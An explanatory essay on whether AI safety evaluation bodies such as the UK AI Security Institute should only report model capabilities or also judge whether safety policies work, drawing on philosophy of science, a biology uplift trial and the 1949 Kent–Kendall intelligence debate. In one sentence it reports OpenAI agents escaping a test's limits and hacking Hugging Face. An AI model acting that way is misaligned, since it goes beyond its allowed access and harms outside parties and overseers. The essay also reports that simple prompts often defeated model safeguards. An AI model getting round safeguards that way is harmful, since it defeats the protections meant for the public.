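# Should AI safety evaluation bodies judge whether policies work, or only describe what models can do?

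## What AI evaluation bodies do and why their remit is disputed

An AI evaluation body is an organisation or team that tests advanced AI models for risk. Under controlled conditions, its staff give a model tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, and write up what the model did. Governments and companies draw on the results when they decide how to handle a new model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) says the field took off in late 2022 and early 2023, led by AI companies and a few non-profit research groups. Governments followed in November 2023.

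Evaluation bodies can be part of a government, part of an AI company, or independent. The best-known government body is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was a template for similar institutes elsewhere. Among the companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has staff who test each major model before release and publish a system card, a long document covering the tests, the results and the model's safeguards. METR, an independent non-profit in California, tests models from several companies. It is best known for estimating how long a task a model can finish on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

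All AI evaluation bodies can report what a model did in a test. People disagree about whether they should also judge if AI safety measures are working. Those measures range from the filters around a single model to company policies and national laws.

### Tests, safety frameworks and who sees the results

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government defined evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, and added that they are not pass/fail tests. These properties include what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

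*How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) lists the main techniques. In red teaming, experts attack a model's safeguards to see what they can get out of it. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model tools such as a web browser and a goal that takes many steps, then watch how far it gets with little human help. A human uplift evaluation measures how much a model helps a person with bad intentions. The AI Safety Institute described this as a comparison with existing tools such as internet search. If people do no better at a harmful task with the model than with a search engine, the model has added little to the danger.

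A result of this kind is specific to the conditions of the test. A model that fails a hacking task may pass it when given a better prompt. The UK government acknowledged this in 2023, when it said AISI might work on the gap between what evaluators get a model to do and what the model can do.

Company teams usually test models against a safety framework, which is the developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was an early one. A framework might commit a company to stronger defences against theft and misuse once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The team tests for that ability, and if the model has it, or the team cannot rule it out, the defences have to be in place before release. A team that applies such a policy does more than describe the model, because it has to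 conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Who sees the results depends on who runs the evaluation. A company's team reports to the executives who decide on release, and the public later gets the system card. Independent evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the developer is normally among the first to read their findings too. AISI shares findings with officials, developers and foreign partners, and publishes a selection. According to Buckley, who writes for the trade association techUK, AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and withholds proprietary and security-sensitive results. Outsiders therefore have little to check. According to the UK government, most evaluations of the most advanced systems in 2023 took place inside the leading companies, and no external party could verify them.

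### A remit without regulatory power

AISI began as a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became a permanent institute that November, at the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The government set it up to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers.

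The same founding paper states that AISI would not be a regulator, determine government regulation, designate any system as "safe", or hold responsibility for release decisions. AISI repeated the point in early 2024, when it explained its approach to testing. As Buckley summarised it, the tests gave early warnings of harm but did not label a system "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer still decided whether to release it.

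AISI never confined itself to capabilities, though. The founding paper also gave it the job of understanding how well safeguards work, and even "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures". In AISI's first published results, in 2024, its testers found that relatively simple prompts could often defeat the safeguards of the models they examined, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. AISI did not judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

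Other governments copied the design. Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave and find that all three were technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. But by late 2024 Britain had committed around £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both tests models and enforces the law.

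The first-wave design was unusual compared with auditing in older industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes for high-risk products and services, and divides an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. Stein and colleagues advised AI regulators to consider connecting audit results to enforcement, which the first AI safety institutes had no power to do. The study does not measure which arrangement works best, so it cannot settle what AISI's role should be.

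In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to others, although its founding paper had listed bias among its subjects. Its relation to policy did not change. AISI would still build up scientific evidence for policymakers to use.

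AISI has also grown. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said it had over a hundred technical staff and would take a significant role in shaping technical standards. Shaping standards is closer to judgement than testing is, because standards define good practice for developers. Araujo and colleagues had already called standards the more prescriptive part of an institute's work.

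The position of these bodies has become less secure. Staff at the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI lost its early access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House intervened.

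Meanwhile, politicians have begun to ask for judgments on whether AI safety policy is working. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, then wrote to Narayan, the minister. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, whether the rules on reporting incidents were adequate, and how confident the government was in developers' own testing. The people best placed to supply evidence on these questions work at AISI. Its directors told the Prime Minister in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

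AISI's formal powers have not grown to match. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published that same month, describes AISI as an expert centre that is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. It also identifies gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any definition of acceptable harm and of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

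### Two arguments about the remit

The case for keeping evaluation bodies to description rests on four premises.

1. Findings about a model can be separated from judgements about policy. AISI's founding remit assumes this, since it has the institute inform regulation without determining it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supplies a democratic reason for the division. Decisions about which risks society should accept, it argues, must rest with a government that answers to Parliament, with research institutions informing them. Testers answer to no electorate.

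2. Evaluators lack the evidence to judge policy. The UK government conceded in 2023 that evaluations might not be able to find the limits of a model's capabilities or give assurance that safeguards are effective. A law or a company policy is harder to assess than a safeguard. An uplift study has a comparison built in, because some people work without the model. Nobody can run the same year twice, once with a law and once without it.

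3. Judging policy invites political pressure. The worry is politicisation, meaning that analysts come to shape their work to fit what those in power want to hear, whether because someone leans on them or because they expect it. Araujo and colleagues think that the first institutes avoided political complications by having no regulatory powers. Their point concerns powers, and applying it to public verdicts takes a further step. It is a short one, since a minister whose policy has just failed an official review has a reason to take an interest in the reviewers.

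4. Judging policy costs evaluators their access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that AISI has no legal right to see a model and relies on the goodwill of the companies. They do not say that criticism would end that goodwill. The premise adds this: a developer that opens an unreleased model to testers, and then reads in public that its safety policy does not work, may be slower to open the next one.

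If these premises hold, an evaluation body does the most good by accurately reporting what models do and leaving the judgment of whether policies work to people with the authority to make it.

The case for judging has three premises.

1. Findings that nobody has tied to a decision go unused. Stein and colleagues recommend that developers fix in advance what they will do for each possible audit result. Araujo and colleagues, too, see the practical value of evaluations in tests that lead to predefined actions. The parliamentary committee points to the gap that remains when nobody has made that connection: under voluntary cooperation, nothing guarantees that anyone will act when AISI and a company reach different conclusions about a model's safety.

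2. Few others have the access and the skill. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments could test for certain national-security dangers, because the work requires secret knowledge. Narayan makes a wider point with a story from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, and they achieved little until 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Laws, on his account, need institutions expert enough to act on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri believe that no other public body is better placed than AISI to support Britain's AI-testing industry, though they add that this would exceed its present remit and need a deliberate political decision. None of these three sources asks AISI to rate government policy. They support the claim about expertise, and the advocate of judging has to supply the rest.

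3. People read silence about a measure as approval of it. A company can announce that a government institute has tested its model, and many readers will hear that the model passed. Support for this premise is indirect. The early insistence that AISI's tests are not a stamp of safety suggests that its founders expected the misreading. A disclaimer may be enough to prevent it, or it may go unread while the announcement travels.

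On this view, an evaluation body that knows a safeguard or policy is failing but reports only test scores withholds the most useful thing it knows.

Someone could accept premises from both lists. An official might agree that AISI's testers know better than anyone how a particular filter fails, and still doubt that they can tell whether an act of Parliament has reduced harm. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as judging a measure. Reporting that testers got past a filter within an hour requires far less evidence and authority than judging whether a law has worked.

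## Where describing ends and judging begins

An evaluation body could publish anything from a test score to a proposal for a new law. That range includes several kinds of statement that people often confuse, although they require different evidence and authority. In an example invented to illustrate them, testers ask an AI model 100 dangerous chemistry questions. Its developer has added a filter to block dangerous answers, and the law requires developers to file a report on their safeguards before releasing a model.

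### Six kinds of statement

A **capability finding** describes what a model did under specified test conditions. For example, testers switch off a model's filter, and the model answers 62 of 100 questions. Others can use that number only if the testers report which version of the model they tested, what they asked, how many attempts they allowed and what they counted as an answer.

A **safeguard finding** states how well a protective measure held up in a test. With the filter on, the model answers 4 of the same 100 questions, so the filter has removed about 94% of the dangerous answers. The finding requires a second run under matching conditions and a description of the attack. If the testers simply typed in the questions, the result shows how well the filter works against an unskilled user. A team that spent a week rewording the questions might get 30 answers.

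A **compliance finding** states whether a developer did what a law, a promise or its own policy required. It also requires the text of the rule and a record of the developer's conduct. Here the developer filed its report, and an inspector can confirm that without knowing any chemistry. The finding would still be true if the filter were useless. Compliance is easy to check when the rule names an act, such as filing a report. If the law demanded "reasonable" safeguards, the inspector would first have to decide what was reasonable.

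An **adequacy judgement** is a statement that protections are or are not enough. Whether 4 answers in 100 is low enough depends on how much harm those answers could do, how many people will ask such questions, and how much risk is acceptable. No test can determine the last of these. If Parliament has set a limit of 5 answers in 100, it has already made that judgement, and the testers only have to check whether the filter meets the limit. A result of 4 in 100 doesn't settle this, because the sample is small. If the 100 questions are a random draw from all the dangerous questions people might ask, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 10%, so the testers cannot be sure that the filter meets the limit.

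A **policy-effect judgement** is a statement that a governance measure did or did not change outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. A minister might credit the reporting law with the filter. But if 8 of the country's 10 developers had filters before the law existed, this developer might well have added one anyway. Or those 8 may have acted early because they saw the law coming. An analyst needs evidence about what would have happened without the law to choose between these explanations, but does not need a view on acceptable risk. A later section covers the methods for getting that evidence. "The law made no difference" is a claim about cause, which is as factual as the count of 62 but much harder to establish.

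A **recommendation** is a statement of what a government or company should do. Even firm proof that the law had no effect would not settle whether to change it. The government could repeal it to save paperwork, keep it so that developers do not quietly drop their filters later, or add a limit on dangerous answers. An adviser has to know the likely effects and costs of each option and say which of those effects and costs matter most.

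Adequacy judgements and recommendations rest on someone's values, while policy-effect judgements rest on a difficult comparison, so the list does not run simply from fact to opinion. An analyst can judge a policy's effects and stop there, as practitioners of net assessment do when they diagnose their own side's policies without prescribing new ones.

### Can a test score be free of value judgements?

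The case for description depends on evaluators being able to separate findings about a model from judgements about policy. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether even a plain finding is free of ethical choices, though the separation seems simple on the list above, where an evaluation body could publish the capability and safeguard findings and leave the rest to others.

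The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make ethical judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of their job. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want near certainty that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison, but they accept weaker evidence that a batch of ball bearings for roller skates is sound. On this argument, a tester who writes "the filter works" has made an ethical decision, because she has judged that 4 answers in 100 are few enough, and her test thorough enough, given what could go wrong.

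Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted Rudner's reasoning but rejected its premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it, because one hypothesis serves many decisions. For example, a doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet about to vaccinate a pet monkey both want to know whether a batch of vaccine is free of live virus, but they need different degrees of confidence.

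Using the batch makes sense if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the probability that the batch is clean, *G* is the gain from using a clean batch and *L* is the loss from using a contaminated one. This means that *p* has to exceed *L*/(*L* + *G*). If the loss is 9 times the gain for the monkey and 999 times the gain for the child, the vet needs a probability above 90% and the doctor needs one above 99.9%. If the tests support a probability of 95%, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply declared the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them.

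Jeffrey's scientist does roughly the job that the UK government designed for AISI. Jeffrey admitted that his view had problems. It needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and physics textbooks state their laws without attaching a probability to each. Rudner had also already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis was no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. He conceded that these difficulties might defeat his own theory, but insisted that they could not save Rudner's.

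AI testers cannot convert a score of 4 in 100 into a probability that the filter will hold after release, because they do not know who will attack it or how.

Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that leaving the final decision to officials does not keep values out, because scientists have already made choices about their methods and how to sort their data, and each choice favours one kind of mistake over another. Her example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

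Researchers must first choose a significance level, which sets how large a difference between exposed and unexposed rats must be before they count it as real. A strict level produces more false negatives, meaning real effects that go unnoticed, so the public may get too little protection, while a lax level produces more false positives, so industry may pay for needless regulation. Larger studies reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

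Classifying tumours under a microscope also involves choices. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three examinations produced different tumour counts. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree on how to class some slides and decided by majority vote. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses caused liver damage that an expert would recognise.

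Values also affected how scientists read the results. The rats showed no significant increase in cancer at the lowest dose, which some scientists took as a sign of a safe threshold. Others pointed out that a study with 50 rats at each dose cannot detect a 1% increase in cancer, which would matter a great deal across a population of millions. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times more dioxin in the environment than countries that did not.

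She wrote that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument. Values help scientists decide which mistake to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt, but they have almost no role when there is almost no doubt.

Grading a model's answers is much like classing those slides. Suppose that, with the filter on, the model gives 4 full answers and 5 vague ones that would still help a trained chemist. A strict grader would report 4, while a cautious one would report 9. An official who sees only the 4 won't know that the grader had to decide whether to count the vague answers.

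Betz (2013) replies in *In defence of the value free ideal* that the grader can report both numbers. The value-free ideal is the principle that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz defends it on democratic grounds, since elected institutions should set a society's goals, not a handful of experts. He thinks the argument from Rudner to Douglas works only if scientists have to give plain answers, and he argues that they can hedge instead. They can give ranges, repeat the analysis with different models and significance levels, or state what follows on each assumption. If they know almost nothing, they can say so, and that statement will be well supported.

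His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, written in 2010 for the panel's fifth report, distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution. Authors are to claim only as much precision as the state of knowledge allows.

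Douglas had anticipated this in a 2009 book, where she wrote that a scientist who reports uncertainty must still decide that her estimate of it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns, and that any remaining doubt has no practical importance. But a very weak claim may be of little use. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and hedging is one of them, because the more a scientist hedges, the less she says. Betz mentions the complaint that officials may ignore very cautious advice or make worse decisions because of it. He finds little evidence for this but thinks it deserves study. The complaint bears directly on AI evaluation because the case for judging begins with the worry that findings go unused.

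Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, though the question is not completely closed, according to Matthew Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University. Evaluation bodies would still do well to follow Betz's advice. Publishing the grading rules along with both counts, 4 and 9, takes little work and lets readers make a choice that would otherwise be hidden from them.

Evaluators can keep their findings apart from recommendations, but not from every judgement about what is important. When the British government removed bias from AISI's list of subjects, it decided which harms mattered most before anyone ran a test. Douglas's argument does not justify going further, because having to decide whether a vague answer counts as dangerous does not give a tester the authority to say whether the law should change.

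### A trial with two readings

A recent experiment shows how much the wording of a careful result can matter. Models do very well on written biology tests, and officials worry that these models could help an amateur make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques.

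A statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, set in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured how much they could help, not how well their safeguards worked.

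| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

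A ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better. P is the probability of that group having an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the models made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. On the main outcome, P was 0.759, and Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference.

An official could find these results reassuring. Of the 77 people who had the best models available, 73 failed to complete the core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The pooled estimate makes an effect larger than 2.6 times unlikely.

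A second official could read the same pages and conclude that the trial was too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the real rates were far lower. They calculated that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The main interval includes both a large benefit from AI and a large handicap. If the true ratio were at the interval's upper end, and the success rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, about 17 in 100 novices with AI would complete the core tasks.

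There were also signs of a benefit that the main outcome did not capture. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the pooled analysis, the probability that AI helped at all on a typical task was 85.5%. Jeffrey wanted scientists to provide probabilities like this one. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the result depends on a statistical model they selected from several. The other models gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

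Douglas's points apply here too. The cell-growing result just misses significance at the usual level of 0.05 but would pass at 0.10. It also passes at 0.05 if one counts only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. After the sessions had ended, the researchers lowered the standard for success in the virus task to a fifth of the original, because limits in their set-up had made the original too hard. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have deliberately biased the result.

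Hong and colleagues disclose all of this, much as Betz would want, but they still had to choose words for their summary. They wrote that the models did not "substantially" increase completion and brought a "modest" benefit. Whether a ratio of 1.4 is modest for making viruses depends on how many people might try and how bad one success would be, and the researchers note that experts do not agree on what counts as a meaningful boost to novices. The IPCC tells its authors to report the unlikely extremes as well as the central estimate, since an improbable outcome can matter greatly if the damage is large or irreversible. By that standard, the headline finding should include the upper end of the interval.

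The capability finding is therefore sound but narrow. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. "No significant difference" describes only what this trial could detect. If an evaluation body shortened it to "AI does not help novices make viruses", it would make a claim that the data do not support, and many readers would take that claim as an adequacy judgement.

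### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

Advisers can do more than state facts or pick a policy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for an expert. The pure scientist stays out of policy. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. The issue advocate argues for one option. The honest broker sets out the available options, and sometimes adds new ones, so that the decision-maker can choose. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows travellers where they could go and leaves the choice to them. Adler (2007), in *Devaluing Science*, stresses the broker's duty to explain the likely consequences and trade-offs of each option.

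In the chemistry example, an honest broker might offer the government three options: leave the law alone, set a limit on dangerous answers, or require an outside test before release. She would say what each would probably cost and prevent, but not which to adopt. She could not do this with test scores alone, because saying what a limit would prevent requires predicting the effect of a policy. Honest brokering therefore relies heavily on judgements about policy effects, even though it avoids recommendations.

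Pielke doubts that any one person can fill this role well, because everyone has biases and few people know everything relevant to an issue. He recommends committees with authority and good connections to policymakers. He also warns against "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert presents a political preference as science. A tester who published the 62 without the 4 because they privately wanted a stricter law would be doing this.

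The best-known rule for where to draw that line comes from the IPCC (2010), which aims to provide information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In its governing principles, the IPCC requires reports to be neutral with respect to policy, but adds that they may need to deal objectively with factors relevant to applying particular policies. Under that rule, an IPCC report could describe what a carbon tax did to emissions but could not tell a government to introduce one.

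The AI counterpart is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, the second in a series that began after the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed. Its stated aim is to bring together scientific evidence for policymakers, and it "does not make specific policy recommendations". According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the UK government commissioned the report, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, and a secretariat inside AISI supported it. AISI staff therefore already help produce a document of this kind.

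Besides describing what models can do, the experts assessed how well different approaches to managing risk work and where they fall short, according to the law firm Wiggin. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act early on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. They also concluded that layered safeguards and stronger institutions "will be necessary", according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary from the digital-policy project CADE. Calling these measures necessary is a judgment that current protections are not enough. It comes close to a recommendation, even if the experts don't tell any government which law to pass.

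Some readers still took the report as a judgment. In Germany, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* carried the heading "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient". The sustainable development institute put "recommends solutions" in its title, although the report disclaims recommendations. Bengio may have encouraged such readings in the press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, where he called the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

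Critics of the IPCC's rule object that it hides judgements more than it prevents them. Pielke accuses the panel of stealth issue advocacy because it slips assumptions into its analysis, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a scholarly chapter on the panel, argues that the IPCC has to handle the contradictions of being both a scientific body and a governmental one. It suggests the panel may have to give up or modify its claim to neutrality to become more useful to governments.

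Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, argues that advisers can be useful without hiding the values involved. They can state a social value as a separate premise, without endorsing it, and prepare several sets of policies for different goals. The same method works for judging whether protection is adequate. Counting only the 4 full answers, the chemistry testers could write: "If the limit is 1 dangerous answer in 100, this filter fails. If it is 20 in 100, the filter passes against this kind of attack. If it is 5 in 100, our test is too small to tell." This wording applies each limit without choosing one, a choice the parliamentary committee would leave to the government. It also makes it hard for a company to present the test as a clean pass. But the method gives a definite answer only once someone has set a limit, and Britain has yet to define acceptable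 harm.

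## The Kent–Kendall exchange of 1949

Intelligence analysts were arguing about how much to say on policy long before anyone tested an AI model. The United States set up the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 to assess what was happening in other countries, and its staff had to work out what they should tell the officials who read their reports. In 1949 two Yale professors with wartime government experience disagreed about this. Sherman Kent, a historian, wrote that analysts should inform decisions but stay apart from the people who make them. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist, replied that such analysts would leave out what leaders most needed to know, which was what their own government could change.

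### Kent's doctrine

During the Second World War Kent ran research teams in the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner. In 1942 his unit worked in the Library of Congress, researching North Africa's ports and railways for the army before the Allied invasion. After the war the researchers moved to the State Department, which split them up and put them under the officials who ran policy for each region. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, which came out in 1949.

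Jack Davis, who had served under Kent at the CIA, sets out the book's doctrine in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (1992). Kent thought analysts should supply expert knowledge of the outside world, and officials who understood American politics should use it to make policy. Analysts did not set objectives, draft plans or carry them out. They stood behind the decision-makers "with the book open at the right page" and pointed to facts that the decision-makers were neglecting. If asked, they could analyse alternative courses of action, but "without indicating choice".

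That permission covers much more than description. It makes Kent's analyst similar to Pielke's honest broker, who has to forecast the effects of each option, but Kent's analyst does so only when asked.

Kent did not want analysts to be remote. He called intelligence that nobody heeds "useless", and he thought analysts could not serve a decision-maker whose mind they did not know. They needed what he called guidance, the kind of instruction a client gives a professional. *The Content of Intelligence*, a declassified paper in the CIA's archive, gives an example from the landings at Algiers. The officer unloading fighter planes there had detailed information about the port, but nobody had told him that barrels of wine and bales of straw covered the docks. He also did not know how wide the streets were, so he took the wings off the planes, although at least one street was wide enough to move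 them intact. The researchers had not realised that he would need this information.

In a 1948 letter, Kent advised the CIA's director to have an analyst attend staff discussions at the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy. The analyst would learn exactly what the officials wanted, and the officials might ask for something different once they knew what analysts could find out. Kerbel and Olcott quote the letter in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*.

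Kent conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. He still wanted analysts kept out of policy offices because of what he expected to happen to them there. The head of the office might use them as spare hands or bury them in trivial questions, though Kent thought a good administrator could limit that. But he saw no solution to analysts' tendency to write what the boss hoped to read. They already found it hard to avoid unsound judgements on difficult questions without also wondering which conclusion would please the boss. This was an everyday form of politicisation, since by "policy" Kent often meant only the slant or line that a particular office had taken.

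Kent wrote that putting analysts under the officials' command might prove "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient". He proposed separate organisations whose members would keep trying to get to know one another. This choice makes sense if distance does more harm than closeness but can be reduced with effort, while the harm from closeness can't be cured. Kent based his view on his own experience, especially the break-up of his research branch, and had no systematic comparison of the two arrangements.

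### Kendall's review

Kendall had run Latin American analysis at the CIA's immediate predecessor in 1946 and 1947. He had read Kent's manuscript and offered advice on it before publication. In his review for World Politics, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), he welcomed the book as a basis for public debate, but he thought American intelligence would improve only very slightly if the government adopted all of Kent's proposals.

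Kendall's best-known complaint was that Kent and the CIA's leaders had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". Because of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, they regarded surprise as the great failure. When violence broke out in Colombia in 1948, the agency was ashamed that it had not told the Secretary of State the day and hour. Kendall thought this treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to the planners, even though the United States was one of the forces that shaped events. He wanted analysts to help leaders influence events by identifying what American action could change.

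Kendall also objected that Kent's researchers had to stop at the three-mile limit, then the usual extent of a country's territorial waters, "even when the thread they are following runs right across it". They never examined alternatives to existing American policies, because such alternatives counted as domestic matters. For example, an analyst could report that falling coffee prices were weakening a Latin American government, but not what would happen if the United States agreed to buy more coffee.

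*The Content of Intelligence* excludes all knowledge of the domestic scene from its definition of strategic intelligence. It also says policymakers should find out how another country will receive a policy they have selected and how that country might counter it. Analysts working to that definition could therefore study the foreign effects of a chosen policy. Kendall's complaint is strongest about how leaders choose a policy, because leaders who hear only about the one they have already selected cannot compare it with another.

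Kendall therefore criticised Kent's research methods as "crassly empirical", meaning that analysts collected and summarised documents. To know which factors matter, an analyst needs some theory of how societies and economies work, so Kendall wanted the agency to hire people for their theoretical training and give them time to think.

Finally, Kendall thought that Kent's analysts would serve the wrong readers. Kent had in mind policy planners such as George Kennan at the State Department. Kendall wanted analysts to inform "politically responsible" leaders, because elected officials base decisions on their picture of the world, and experts should improve that picture. Davis believes Kendall meant the leaders of Congress in particular.

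### A test result as a contingent prediction

In a footnote, Kendall proposed contingent prediction as an alternative to ordinary forecasting, which makes absolute predictions such as "General DeGaulle will come to power this day six months." A contingent prediction lists the factors that will decide whether and when he comes to power, and the ways outsiders could influence each one.

Charles de Gaulle had resigned as head of the French government in 1946 and was leading an opposition movement. Kendall left the list of factors blank, but it might have included the price of bread, quarrels among the governing parties and the amount of American aid. The list would have shown the president where he could act, whereas an absolute forecast would have given him a date to prepare for. Because the United States decided how much aid to give, an analyst could not have completed the list without crossing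 the three-mile limit.

An AI capability finding can be rewritten in the same way. In the invented chemistry test, the model gave 62 dangerous answers in 100 without its filter, 4 with it, and 30 with it once a team had reworded the questions. An absolute prediction might be that someone will use the model to make a chemical weapon within a year. The test could not support that. A contingent prediction might read:

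> The number of dangerous answers people get from this model will depend largely on how many people can use it without its filter and how many learn to reword their questions before the developer blocks the method. The developer or the government can influence both.

The test results can be used to compare these factors. Suppose people ask the model 1,000 dangerous questions a month, similar to those in the test. If every question goes through the filter and nobody rewords any, the model gives about 40 dangerous answers. If a share *s* of the questions goes to copies without a filter, the expected number is 1,000 × [0.62*s* + 0.04(1 − *s*)], or 40 + 580*s*. If that share is a tenth, the expected number is 98. If all the questions go through the filter but a tenth use the team's rewording, it is 40 + 260 × 0.1, or 66.

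Unfiltered copies are therefore the bigger danger when the two shares are equal. Rewording becomes the bigger danger if it accounts for more than about 2.2 times as many questions as unfiltered copies do. The testers do not know which share will be larger, but a minister now knows to find that out.

This prediction goes further than a capability finding because it covers what would happen if people strengthened or removed a protection. It is neither an adequacy judgement nor a recommendation, because it leaves open whether 98 answers a month is too many and what anyone should do.

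It still depends on which factors testers choose to list. Testers who mention filters and leave out the sale of dangerous chemicals will draw the minister's attention to AI companies and away from chemical suppliers. According to Ard's (2026) review of Peter Grace's book *The Intelligence Intellectuals*, the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. made the same objection to the social science that influenced the early CIA, arguing that choosing facts already requires a value judgement. Testers can reduce the problem by naming the important factors they did not study.

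### The CIA after 1949

Davis searched for a real debate between the two men and found little evidence of one. Kent thanked Kendall in his preface, along with more than 30 other people, and made no major changes across the three drafts of his chapter on policymakers. He kept a copy of the review, on which he mocked Kendall's claim to have been an intelligence "official". Kendall wrote almost nothing more on the subject. Davis concludes that Kendall was nearly alone in his views, which at least some contemporaries thought irresponsible.

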